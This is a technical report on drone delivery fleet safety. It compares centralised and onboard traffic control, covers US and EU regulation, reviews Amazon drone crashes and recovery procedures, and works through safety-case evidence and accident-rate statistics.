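Drones without central planning had up to ten times as many predicted conflicts, but they resolved most of them in the air and ended up with about as many actual breaches as centrally planned drones. The hybrid approach had the fewest breaches, including when rogue aircraft were present, though it caused longer delays.

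Sharing control does not explain all of the hybrid's advantage. Its planner also sent traffic around the city centre on something like a ring road, where drones flew in the same direction at similar speeds, and the three designs used different airspace layouts. The project's summary, Metropolis 2, concludes that the degree of centralisation was not a main factor in safety and that aligning traffic could greatly reduce conflicts. For an operator, choosing the shape of the routes is therefore as important as choosing who controls the drones.

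The two studies had opposite results on fairness. Onboard avoidance spread detours least evenly in the Boeing simulations but spread delays most evenly in the Vienna study. One likely reason is that the Boeing aircraft could only turn, so some might have to take very long detours, while the Vienna drones could slow down or change height.

*Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) went further towards full autonomy, simulating up to 40 aircraft flying through 18 linked corridors with no central controller and without sharing their intentions. They had been trained in a single corridor with five aircraft. In the full network, they were closer to one another than the required 150 metres for 3 to 4% of their time in corridors, and at least 97% completed their routes. At its peak the network handled about 14 aircraft a minute,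 close to the theoretical limit of 15.

However, these aircraft entered at a fixed rate, so something outside them still controlled the flow. With 40 aircraft and two merges in a row, only 88% finished in time. The simulation also left out wind, equipment failures and lost communications, and the researchers say real aircraft would still need a separate safety layer to intervene when two come too close.

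Sabet's comparison includes intruders, which are aircraft that do not cooperate with the fleet. In one test with many intruders at 50 drones per square kilometre, planning alone led to 42 conflicts with them. Onboard control without messages cut this to six, and drones that also exchanged messages had none. The messages could not change how the intruders flew, but they kept the fleet's own drones from creating new conflicts as they avoided the intruders.

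### Who is legally responsible

The United States has not yet finalized its rules. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, responsible for its flights. Part 146 would regulate service suppliers, called automated data service providers. An operator could buy its planning from a supplier but would still be responsible for what its drone does.

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. Under the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the rule for comment, drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft unless:

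- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, the standard aircraft beacon, or an approved alternative
- the flight is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the flight is over an area in the highest of the FAA's population categories

Drones would have to be able to detect and avoid aircraft without beacons only in Class B and C airspace and over the most populated areas. Elsewhere, a paramotor pilot with no beacon would have to give way to a drone the pilot might never see. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way. The FAA had considered requiring beacons for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but left the requirement out because of the cost and burden.

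Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not the aircraft carries a beacon. Drones should do this regardless of who has the right of way, because right of way determines who was at fault but doesn't prevent a collision.

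The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, but its contents were not public (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). The agency then missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Operators should keep right-of-way rules in settings they can change, because the exceptions may change in the final rule.

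Since January 2023, EU Regulation 2021/664 has applied in areas that a country designates as U-space. Certified service providers authorise each flight there and tell operators about nearby traffic. The operator must act on that information to avoid a collision, so it remains responsible for the manoeuvre even though the provider approved the plan. A companion regulation requires crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control to make themselves electronically visible in U-space. The FAA declined to impose this burden on pilots.

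### The case for each side

The best argument for central authority is that the orchestrator has information about the whole fleet. It tracks each drone's battery charge and next order, can delay the flight whose delay matters least, and can prevent a chain of dodges. But its information is only as accurate as the latest reports. In Vienna, central planning had few extra breaches in light wind and more when the wind reached 5 knots, which is still weak. A fleet therefore needs onboard avoidance even if its planner is excellent.

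Central control also gives investigators one set of decisions to examine and regulators one main program to approve. This saves less verification work than it seems to, because engineers must also verify the fallback that the drone needs for when the centre fails. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues object that central planning takes a huge effort to verify and needs costly infrastructure, while their negotiation method uses simpler logic and needs no such infrastructure.

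Ownership is a stronger reason than traffic volume for giving drones authority onboard. Weyns and colleagues note that central control may be impossible when a system spans several companies and none trusts another to command its equipment. Supporters of onboard authority often cite traffic volume instead. *Game-theoretical approach to decentralized multi-drone conflict resolution and emergent traffic flow operations* (2023) argues that planning every drone's path centrally is neither feasible nor practical with the traffic expected in future. This is unconvincing for today's fleets, since the central planner in the Vienna simulations handled thousands of flights.

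Onboard control also keeps working when the radio link or the server fails. However, it depends on the drone's own sensors, and Sabet's results with false positions show how badly it can fail. A drone that detects that its position may be wrong should therefore have less freedom to act on its own. For example, it could slow down, keep a larger distance from other drones, and stop making agreements with its neighbours.

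The boundary between drone and orchestrator control will move as the technology improves. If a shared network could check a new route in 5 seconds instead of 30, the orchestrator could lead at 640 metres instead of 1,640. Operators should measure their response times in real traffic and recalculate these distances whenever they change the planning software, the radio equipment or the drones' speed.

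## Recovering after an accident

Even when an operator has settled who controls what, a drone can crash while the rest of the fleet is still in the air. Iqbal and colleagues' process requires recovery paths and time limits but leaves the operator to define both. The table gives a procedure to start from. Its times are suggested targets, not legal deadlines.

| Step | Who does it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
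| Detect that a drone is down | The orchestrator raises the alarm, and a remote pilot checks it | Within seconds of the last position report |
| Warn and reroute the others | The orchestrator stops take-offs and reroutes its own drones; the service supplier warns other companies | Within a minute |
| Send people to the site | The remote pilot calls the emergency services, and the operator sends a recovery team | The call within minutes, the team within the hour |
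| Preserve data | The recovery team on site, and engineers at the control centre | Before anyone moves the drone or switches it on |
| Report | The operator's safety manager, to the aviation authority | The same day |
| Find the cause | The operator's engineers and government investigators | Days for a first explanation, weeks or months for an official finding |
| Decide when to resume | The safety manager, or the authority if it ordered the halt | When the cause no longer threatens the drones that will fly |

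### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a narrative for each drone, and both appear in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025). Together they give a fairly exact timeline of events.

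| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from Amazon's site |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the site |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane; the crane operator feels an impact and stops work |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the site |
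| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, with the drone about 60 feet up |

Amazon's crews normally scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that went up at 8 a.m. could stand in the route for about four hours before the next scan. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet, and the drones' planned height was about 200 feet.

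There was enough time after the first impact to stop the second flight. The second drone stayed on the ground for more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped, then flew for 99 seconds before it began to drop. The investigators do not record when Amazon's staff noticed that the first drone had stopped sending data, or whether anybody at the crane contacted them.

The first drone's silence was also ambiguous, because its track ends in level flight at its normal height, as it would if its radio had failed. The second drone's track shows a drop of about 145 feet in four seconds, far from any landing place. If the live position reports matched these recorded tracks, software could have recognised the second accident as a crash at once, but not the first.

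An operator therefore needs a rule for what to do when a drone goes silent. A simple one is to launch no other drones towards the place where it went silent until someone has explained why. This would delay few deliveries. A site with 200 flights over a ten-hour day launches one every three minutes, so a ten-minute hold delays about three deliveries. Even if one flight in 1,000 went silent for a harmless reason, the site would need such a hold about once every five days.

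The crane operator knew of the impact before anyone else could have been sure of it. If every drone carried a printed phone number, answered by someone who could stop take-offs, a bystander could alert that person to an accident within a minute or two.

### Why an unknown cause calls for a fleet-wide plan

Step U3 in Iqbal and colleagues' process calls for a plan from the orchestrator in the minutes after a crash, when the cause is usually unknown. The plan has to cover the whole fleet because any of the other drones might be in danger until someone finds the cause.

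| Possible cause | Other drones at risk | What would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle on the route | Those due to pass the same spot | Closing the area around the last reported position |
| A software fault that appears in certain weather | All drones with that software in that weather | Stopping take-offs at every site, and keeping drones out of the weather |
| Interference with satellite navigation | All drones nearby | Larger distances, and a switch to other sensors |
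| An error in the orchestrator's plans | All drones that are following its plans | Fallbacks already stored on the drones |
| A worn part in one drone | None, unless others have the same worn part | Inspection |

The Tolleson crane crash belongs in the first row, and two crashes in Oregon belong in the second. Two Amazon drones crashed during tests there in December 2024 because their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, mistook rain for the ground, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up. NTSB investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Closing the airspace around the two crash sites would not have protected anyone, because drones running the same software could fail the same way elsewhere.

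A sensible first response guards against as many possible causes of the accident as it can. The orchestrator would stop take-offs everywhere, close the area around the lost drone, and bring the airborne drones down by routes that avoid both that area and any bad weather. As evidence arrives, the orchestrator can drop the precautions that no longer apply. For example, once a field worker reports a crane at the crash site, drones on the other side of town can fly again.

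A single drone could not make this plan because it has no data on which software nearby drones run, or on whether a drone five miles away has just disappeared. The plan also requires people to do things that no aircraft can, such as phoning a crane company or clearing a landing pad.

The protections sometimes conflict. Calling all the drones home protects them from an obstacle elsewhere, but it could send them through the rain that caused the crash. If the orchestrator may have caused the accident, the remote pilot may have to stop it from issuing new routes and let the drones use their stored fallbacks. The operator should decide in advance who can make that choice, since one pilot may be watching 100 drones.

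### Bringing twenty drones down

A recall can create a new emergency if too many drones arrive at once. Suppose an operator recalls 20 drones to a site that can handle one landing a minute, and the first lands after one minute. If each drone has 15 minutes of battery left, 15 can land there and the other five must land elsewhere.

Small changes to the assumptions alter the result a good deal.

| Arrangement | Drones that can land | Drones that need another place |
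|---|---|---|
| One site, using all 15 minutes of charge | 15 | 5 |
| One site, keeping 3 minutes in reserve | 12 | 8 |
| One site, with its pad blocked for the first 5 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Two sites, each landing one drone a minute | 20 | 0 |

A drone also needs enough charge to reach the site. An Amazon site serves an area of about 175 square miles, so if the area is a circle centered on the site, its edge is about 7.5 miles away. At 60 miles an hour, a drone at the edge would take 7.5 minutes to reach the site and use half of its remaining charge.

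Drones will usually have different amounts of charge, so the orchestrator should land those with the least charge first. It can check whether all the drones can land in time by listing them in that order. The fifth drone needs enough charge for at least five minutes of flight, the twelfth needs enough for at least twelve, and so on, plus any reserve. The orchestrator could run this check before every take-off and hold any flight that would make a safe recall impossible. An average Amazon site probably has only about five drones in the air at once, so this limit matters more for the larger fleets that companies are planning.

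Landed drones must also make way for the next ones. *Resilient Composition of Drone Services for Delivery* (Shahzaad, Bouguettaya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which each station has five charging pads, and one of the drones in the data takes 2.24 hours to recharge fully. If recalled drones stayed on those pads to charge, the sixth to arrive would have no space. A person or machine has to move a drone off the pad every minute.

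Most of this is impossible to arrange during the emergency itself. Before it flies, the operator needs:

- other landing places, with the owners' permission, that staff have checked for cables and people
- a measured landing rate for each place, including the time to clear the pad
- a different choice of landing place for drones on different routes, so that they don't all head for the same one
- a holding pattern with enough space between the waiting drones
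- a copy of each drone's fallback on board, in case the radio network caused the emergency

### A drone that is lost but still flying

Some drones cannot join a recall because they cannot determine their location. In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) tested a way to bring such a drone back to its group without letting it enter a forbidden area.

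In the simulation, ten drones patrolled zone 13, the centre of a map of 25 square zones arranged five by five and numbered row by row from the top left. Outside zone 13, a drone could sense that it had crossed from one zone into another but could not tell exactly where it was. Everything outside the map was a no-fly zone. Zones 10 and 16 were also unsafe, because a drone there could drift into the no-fly zone without detecting it.

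At the start of each run, the researchers moved one randomly chosen drone to an outer zone. The recovery software had only a list of zones where the drone might be. It then computed a supervisor, a set of rules that determines which moves the drone may make after each observation. The calculation treats recovery as a game that the supervisor wins only if the drone gets back to zone 13 safely, however the surroundings respond within the limits of the model. The supervisor therefore forbids any move that would be unsafe from even one zone on the list.

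| Zones where the drone might be | Time to return, by actual starting zone |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 38.1 s from zone 1; 32.5 s from zone 2 |
| 1, 6, 11 | 110.3 s from zone 1; 129.0 s from zone 6; 16.4 s from zone 11 |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 65.9 s from zone 1; 262.5 s from zone 2; 27.5 s from zone 6; 122.9 s from zone 7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No safe solution |

The last case fails because the drone could be anywhere in the top row, and no move is safe from every zone there. Going north would take it off the map from any of those zones, going west would do so from zone 1, and going east would do so from zone 5. Going south from zone 5 would take it into the unsafe zone 10. The simulated drone therefore stalled.

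Even when a solution existed, uncertainty about a drone's position could make its return much slower. A drone that started in zone 2 returned in 32.5 seconds when the list had two possible zones, but took 262.5 seconds when it had four. Burns and colleagues warn that the times do not show which route is best, but the eightfold difference is a good reason to keep tracking a failed drone for as long as possible, as step U5 in Iqbal and colleagues' process requires. Each position report that rules out a zone may save battery charge.

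After re-entering the patrol area, the drone followed a second supervisor, which made it wait in one place until the group reached it. A delivery drone has no group to rejoin, so it would need a landing site instead.

The method handles only one lost drone at a time. Burns and colleagues say the theory would allow more, but that preventing collisions between several recovering drones needs further work. This is a serious limit for a delivery fleet, because jammed satellite navigation would probably affect every drone in the area. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of zones and events, and running it on a real drone is left to future work. An operator could calculate supervisors in advance for the most likely lists of zones, and store a simple landing procedure for cases with no solution, since a stalled drone still uses up its battery.

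### Damaged drones and overhead cables

Onboard contingency management deals with a drone that can still determine its position but can no longer fly properly. An Amazon drone made what the company calls a safe contingent landing in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, after it had made a delivery and clipped a thin overhead internet cable, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. Amazon rehearses such failures in testing, with problems such as fog and obstructed landing zones (FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*).

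A similar strike a year later ended worse. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone leaving a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The customer, Jim Brennan, watched it rise into the wire and then struggle to fly. It hit the roof of a neighbour's garage, lifting shingles and leaving a gap that would let in rain (Kimmins (2026), *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*).

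A contingency landing needs height, time and enough working propellers. A drone that loses a propeller just above the rooftops has little height or time, so avoiding cables protects it better than relying on such a landing. According to DroneXL, Amazon's drone drops its packages from about 15 feet, so it has to descend among cables and climb out again. A drone that lowers its package on a tether can stay above them.

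Under step F4 of Iqbal and colleagues' process, the feedback after Waco might have included a cable survey of every delivery address, or a rule that the drone climbs out along the path it descended. Whatever Amazon changed, thin cables remained a hazard a year later. The Waco and Michigan strikes may still have had different causes, and investigators have not published a finding on the Michigan accident.

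### People at the site, evidence and reports

The Michigan drone damaged the garage and also got tangled in power lines. The utility, DTE Energy, briefly cut power to the nearby home so that the drone could be taken down. In Tolleson, the first drone's battery came out in the crash and burned on the ground. A recovery team therefore needs phone numbers for the fire service, the police and the electricity company, and staff who know how to handle a damaged battery. Everyone should stay away from a drone in a power line until the utility confirms that the line is dead.

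Amazon sends a recovery team to take the drone back to its base for inspection, according to FLYING. Before moving it, the team should photograph the drone and its surroundings and note the position of every loose part. Engineers should copy the drone's memory before testing it. In Tolleson, investigators recovered the flight data from the first drone despite the battery fire, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

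Much of the evidence is on servers. The control centre should save:

- the lost drone's plan, position reports and software version
- every command that the orchestrator sent, and every confirmation
- the positions of nearby drones, including those of other companies
- weather data and the records of obstacle scans

Without the scan record from Tolleson, for example, investigators could not have shown that the crew finished its scan about half an hour before the crane began to go up.

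Careful handling matters more because government investigators may never see the site. The NTSB did not travel to the scene of an Amazon test crash in Oregon on 21 February 2025, according to its final report (Adam Report, *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025*, 2025), and it declined to investigate the Waco cable strike. In such cases, the company whose drone crashed holds most of the evidence about the cause. Sending the authority a copy of the data on the first day would protect both the investigation and the company's credibility.

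The Michigan accident happened on a Friday. The FAA posted its preliminary notice the following Monday and opened an investigation, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). The notice mentions the cable, the garage and the power lines in one sentence. The NTSB was at first gathering information and had not decided whether to investigate, though Aviation Week lists both agencies as investigating.

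Other operators that fly over the same streets need to know about an unexpected crane or a jammed satellite signal within minutes, because an official notice three days later would come too late to help them.

### Finding the cause and deciding when to resume

An official finding takes much longer than any fleet can wait. The final report on the February 2025 test crash was public by 10 May, at most 78 days after the crash. The investigators' narratives of the Tolleson crane collisions were public within about three weeks, but in late November 2026, more than a year after the collisions, Slashdot still listed them as under investigation by federal regulators.

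Operators therefore resume on their own judgement. Amazon paused deliveries near Phoenix after the crane collisions and said it would restart them two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). The crane was only part of the cause. The drones had also failed to avoid a large stationary object in daylight with ten miles of visibility, and the scan schedule had left hours in which new obstacles could appear. Either weakness could affect Amazon's other sites. Restarting so soon would be defensible if the crane had been the only cause, since it was in one place and came down the same day.

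In January 2025, the month after the Oregon rain crashes, Amazon stopped deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, and College Station, Texas, the two places it then served. It was the company's widest pause on record. Stopping at both sites was right for a fault in shared software, but if the delivery drones already had the faulty update in December, they flew with it until the halt.

Both pauses followed drones that hit the ground or a crane. There appears to be no documented collision between two delivery drones on commercial flights, and so no example of a fleet recovering from one. FLYING mentions collisions among Amazon's earlier test failures, but those tests took place away from customers. Recovery from a mid-air collision would be harder, partly because two companies might own the drones and partly because debris from both would fall at the same time, possibly some distance apart.

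A safety manager could use these questions to decide whether to resume:

- Does the explanation fit all the evidence, including what the drone's own avoidance system did?
- Which other drones, sites and weather conditions share the cause?
- What has changed since the crash, and has someone tested the change?
- If the explanation is wrong, what would the next accident look like, and would the orchestrator notice it in time?

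If the danger is limited to one route, the operator can close that route and fly everywhere else. If nobody knows how far the danger extends, the fleet should stay grounded or restart in stages, for instance with a few drones over open land in dry weather. A staged restart also gives a little evidence about whether the fault is fixed. If a fault causes one crash in 10,000 flights, a day of 200 flights has a 98% chance of passing without a crash even if nobody has fixed it.

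Today a manager can work through such questions by hand because accidents are rare. Besides the Michigan crash, Amazon had at least one other in 2026, when a drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas (FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*). Amazon's target is 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. If one flight in 250,000 crashed, a rate in line with two crashes over several hundred thousand deliveries, Amazon would have 2,000 crashes a year, more than five a day. An operator of that size would need software to take the first steps of the procedure, and could not stop its whole fleet after each crash.

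### Deliveries interrupted by the accident

Research on completing disrupted deliveries has mostly dealt with delays and closed routes. *Reactive Composition of UAV Delivery Services in Urban Environments* (Lee, Shahzaad and colleagues, 2024) considers drones that fly between rooftop stations. When one link in a drone's route fails, the software can search the whole network for the best new route or save time by searching only near the failed link.

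They compared three ways of limiting the search with a standard shortest-path search.

| Where the software searches | Computing time saved | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| A circle around the break | 9% | 14% |
| The areas near the break, chosen by how many stations they contain | 79% | 11% |
| A narrow area between the two ends, widened if necessary | 60% | 10% |

In another comparison, using the narrow area saved only 16% of the computing time and added 1.2% to the distance. On a map of central Sydney, it took twice as long as the standard search because drawing the area took longer than the search itself.

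Limiting the search is a poor trade for one drone. A standard search through a few thousand stations should take well under a second on an ordinary computer, so limiting it could save only a fraction of a second. Flying 10% farther on a 5-kilometre trip adds 500 metres, or about 19 seconds at 27 metres a second, and uses charge that a rerouted drone may need. Limiting the search makes more sense if the software has to test thousands of possible routes for many drones at once.

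Shahzaad and colleagues simulated fleets of 50 to 80 drones and 10 to 60 stations, with failures at 10% to 50% of the stations. A failure meant that a drone reached a station early or late, or found no free charging pad, and none of the simulated drones crashed. After a failure, the software replanned only the affected part of the delivery and then rejoined the original plan. Even at high failure rates, delivery times stayed close to those from a search of every possible route, which took far longer to compute.

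Both studies also keep each parcel on the same drone for the whole delivery. Shahzaad and colleagues suggest that handing parcels to spare drones could shorten deliveries, but leave this for later work. After a crash, the orchestrator therefore has to replace the parcel rather than transfer it. For a shampoo order, the shop can send another bottle or a refund. For blood, the orchestrator should find the nearest clinic or warehouse with stock and a drone that the accident has not grounded, or else send a car.

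Until someone knows the cause of an accident, it is safer for recalled drones to bring their parcels back, even when they are a minute from the customer. In both cable accidents, the drone hit the cable just after dropping its package.

A halt also leaves a backlog. If a site receives 20 orders an hour and stops for two hours, 40 orders are waiting when it restarts. If it can then fly 30 an hour, the backlog shrinks by ten an hour and takes four hours to clear. Sending half of the waiting orders by van would cut that to two hours and ease the pressure to launch drones faster than usual on the day of an accident.

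## Showing that the fleet is safe enough

Before a fleet first flies or restarts after a crash, its operator has to convince an aviation authority or its own managers that the fleet is safe enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, the test reports may all be accurate but omit the situation that causes an accident.

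The main alternative is to follow a prescribed development process, as the makers of airliner software do. Hawkins and colleagues, cited by Aniculaesei, compared the two approaches using aircraft braking software as an example. They found that a safety argument can complement a prescribed process by explaining how the results of each step support safety.

### A case for minimum separation

A usable safety claim might be that, over a given suburb and in winds of up to 10 metres a second, two drones come within 40 metres of each other less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and that the fleet recovers safely when they do. "Drones in this fleet keep the minimum separation" is too vague to test, and a single breach would disprove it. To support the more specific claim, the operator needs a branch of the safety argument for each layer.

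| Branch | What the operator claims | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The spacing allows for errors and delays | Measured position errors, turning and braking tests | Larger or longer-lasting errors |
| Planning | Drones that follow their plans stay 40 m apart | Software tests, checks of registered plans | A neighbour's software that compares plans wrongly |
| Monitoring | The orchestrator notices a stray drone in time to act | Recorded delays between straying and warning | A drone that reports a wrong position |
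| Tactical separation | Drones adjust speed or path before a breach | Traffic simulations, flight tests | Lost messages |
| Collision avoidance | The last-resort manoeuvre prevents nearly all remaining collisions | Simulated encounters, flight tests | Two drones that dodge the same way |
| Control | The drone and the orchestrator do not steer against each other | STPA, tests with late commands | A software change on either side |
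| Recovery | The other drones can land safely after an accident | Recall checks before take-off, rehearsals | A blocked landing site |

The collision avoidance and recovery branches support the second half of the claim, about what happens after a breach. The collision avoidance branch does not really support the first half, the 40-metre minimum, because a drone that dodges at the last moment may miss its neighbour by 10 metres, which prevents a crash but still breaches the minimum.

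### The European risk assessment

In Europe, operators in the middle risk category, which includes most drone delivery, can make their safety case with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the current version, 2.5, in September 2025 and describes it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Some flights may continue under version 2.0 because, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), the authority accepted new applications under that version until 31 March 2026 and issues approvals that last two years.

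The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's width, its maximum speed and the highest population density beneath the operation. A drone up to 3 metres wide and no faster than 35 metres a second starts at class 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The operator can lower the class with mitigations. For example, showing that buildings would shelter most people from a crash lowers it by one or two points.

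The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. SafeTeam's *Drone Risk Assessment Digital Assistant* (2025), a report from an EU-funded project, applies it to drones that inspect a railway line in southern France. Low flight over countryside is class b, low flight in controlled airspace is class c, and flight near airports is class d. An operator can move from c to b by showing that local crewed traffic is as sparse as it is over countryside.

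Together, the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. BUBBLES used these levels for its separation distances. The same 3-metre drone over the same suburb can end up at three different levels.

| What the operator shows | Ground risk | Air risk | SAIL | Who vouches for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 6 | c | V | EASA, with a type certificate |
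| Shelter, at low robustness | 5 | c | IV | EASA, with a design verification report |
| Shelter, at medium robustness | 4 | c | IV | EASA, with a design verification report |
| The same shelter, plus evidence of little crewed traffic | 4 | b | III | The designer, if the authority accepts its statement |

The level also sets how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. EASA grades both the quality of each measure and the proof of it, and the lower grade counts. For example, an excellent training programme gets a low grade if the operator only declares that it meets the objective.

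These steps are meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is below one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion in mostly controlled airspace. Because these are hourly rates, the number of deaths they allow grows with the fleet. If Amazon reached its goal of 500 million deliveries a year and each flight lasted 15 minutes, its drones would fly 125 million hours a year. At the ground limit, they would kill 125 people a year, so a regulator might also want to limit total deaths per year.

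### Many drones and outside services

SORA covers collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, but EASA leaves collisions between two drones to future revisions. EASA expects operators with many drones in the air to have a strategy for keeping their own drones apart, but sets no target for how well it must work. An operator can therefore complete a SORA without showing that its drones keep the minimum separation. Aniculaesei cites a study by Capitán and colleagues, who applied SORA to several drones filming together and found limitations for operations with more than one drone.

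When drones fly relative to each other, as in a light show, EASA recommends that operators look for faults that could affect several drones at once. Delivery drones fly independently, so the recommendation does not strictly cover them. A delivery operator should look for these faults anyway, because its drones share software, navigation signals and an orchestrator.

The rules for outside services are more developed. They cover communications, satellite navigation and U-space providers, and become stricter as the SAIL rises:

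- At levels I and II, the operator declares that the service performs well enough.
- At level III, it needs evidence, such as a service agreement, and a way to monitor the service during flight.
- From level IV, it must also demonstrate the service's performance, and the authority or a body it designates must validate the claim.

These rules define a safety-critical service as one whose loss would directly cause the operator to lose control of the flight, but an orchestrator can also be dangerous while it is working, for example if it sends a drone into another's path. A company's own fleet software is not an outside service, so the operator has to cover it elsewhere in the safety case. SORA also leaves out security, although forged messages could defeat several layers of protection at once.

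SafeTeam reports that experts are preparing SORA 3.0, with a more accurate model of air risk.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Analysis can cover situations that nobody has flown. STPA can identify a dangerous reroute, and a mathematical proof can show that two drones stay apart as long as their position errors stay within a limit. But an operator still has to measure how often real errors exceed that limit.

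Simulation can estimate the risk of encounters that are too rare or dangerous to test in flight. The simulated risk ratio for Amazon's better avoidance rule is 3.47%, with a range of roughly 2.5% to 5% due to chance alone. A longer run would narrow that range but would not correct any errors in the models of the camera or of how helicopters fly. EASA therefore asks for a justification of the simulated environment when simulation is used to support a claim.

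Flight tests can check those models against real aircraft. Engineers can fly drones at the edge of radio range or in the strongest permitted wind, or deliberately disable a part to see whether the drone stays under control. EASA says such induced-failure tests may help an operator's case, but authorities are still working out how to count them as evidence. Few test programmes produce enough close encounters to estimate the rate of a rare failure, so their results are most useful for validating a simulation.

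Operating records are the only evidence that includes real customers, neighbours and weather together, but they contain few serious events. Operators can learn more from them by predicting how often drones will stray or dodge and comparing the prediction with the record. A fleet that dodges five times as often as its simulation predicted has a problem even if no drone has crashed.

### How many accident-free hours are enough

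If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of having none in N hours is e^(−λN). After N hours without an accident, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. At that rate λN = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the bound is about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, the operator would have had less than a 5% chance of flying N hours without an accident.

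The table shows how long it would take to support different claims with evidence from flying alone, if each site makes 200 flights of 15 minutes a day, or 50 flight hours.

| Claim | Accident-free hours needed | One site | Eleven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one loss of control per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 60 days | 6 days |
| Less than one collision between drones per 40,000 hours | 120,000 | 6.6 years | 7 months |
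| Less than one death per million hours | 3 million | 164 years | 15 years |
| Less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million hours | 30 million | 1,640 years | 149 years |

A single fatal accident raises the requirement from three million hours to about 4.7 million. A fleet that averages one death per million hours has only a 5% chance of flying three million hours without one. A fleet ten times safer has a 74% chance, so a fleet must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

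EASA uses the same rule to set minimum test times of 30, 300 and 3,000 failure-free hours for SAIL I, II and III. This implies that a fleet at SAIL III may lose control about once in 1,000 hours. To meet the target of one death per million hours, no more than one in 1,000 of those losses of control can kill somebody, and the operator has to rely on assumptions about population and shelter to show this. Those assumptions may be too favourable for deliveries, because drones descend and climb at customers' homes. In Michigan the customer was watching when the drone hit the cable.

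Operators can also use a good record to expand. In EASA's example, a company approved at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre flies 3,000 hours without losing control. It could then fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, with everything else unchanged, provided it has dealt with any new hazards in the busier areas. An authority may let operators pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. EASA calls using test hours to support SAIL IV infeasible in one place but allows it in others.

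### What the published records support

Reliable accident rates for delivery drones are hard to find because operators announce deliveries but rarely publish flight hours and accidents together. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates, the agency's approval for air carriers, but gives no accident rate for them.

The rough figure of one crash per 250,000 flights for Amazon, or four per million, assumes two crashes in 500,000 deliveries. With two crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 6.3 divided by the number of deliveries, or 12.6 per million. The true rate could be higher if Amazon made fewer deliveries or if some crashes did not make the news.

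Zipline's much longer record would still not be enough by itself to show that the European ground target is met. Even if none of its 2.5 million deliveries had killed anyone and every flight had lasted an hour, the upper bound would be 1.2 deaths per million flight hours. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but the record mixes different aircraft, software and countries.

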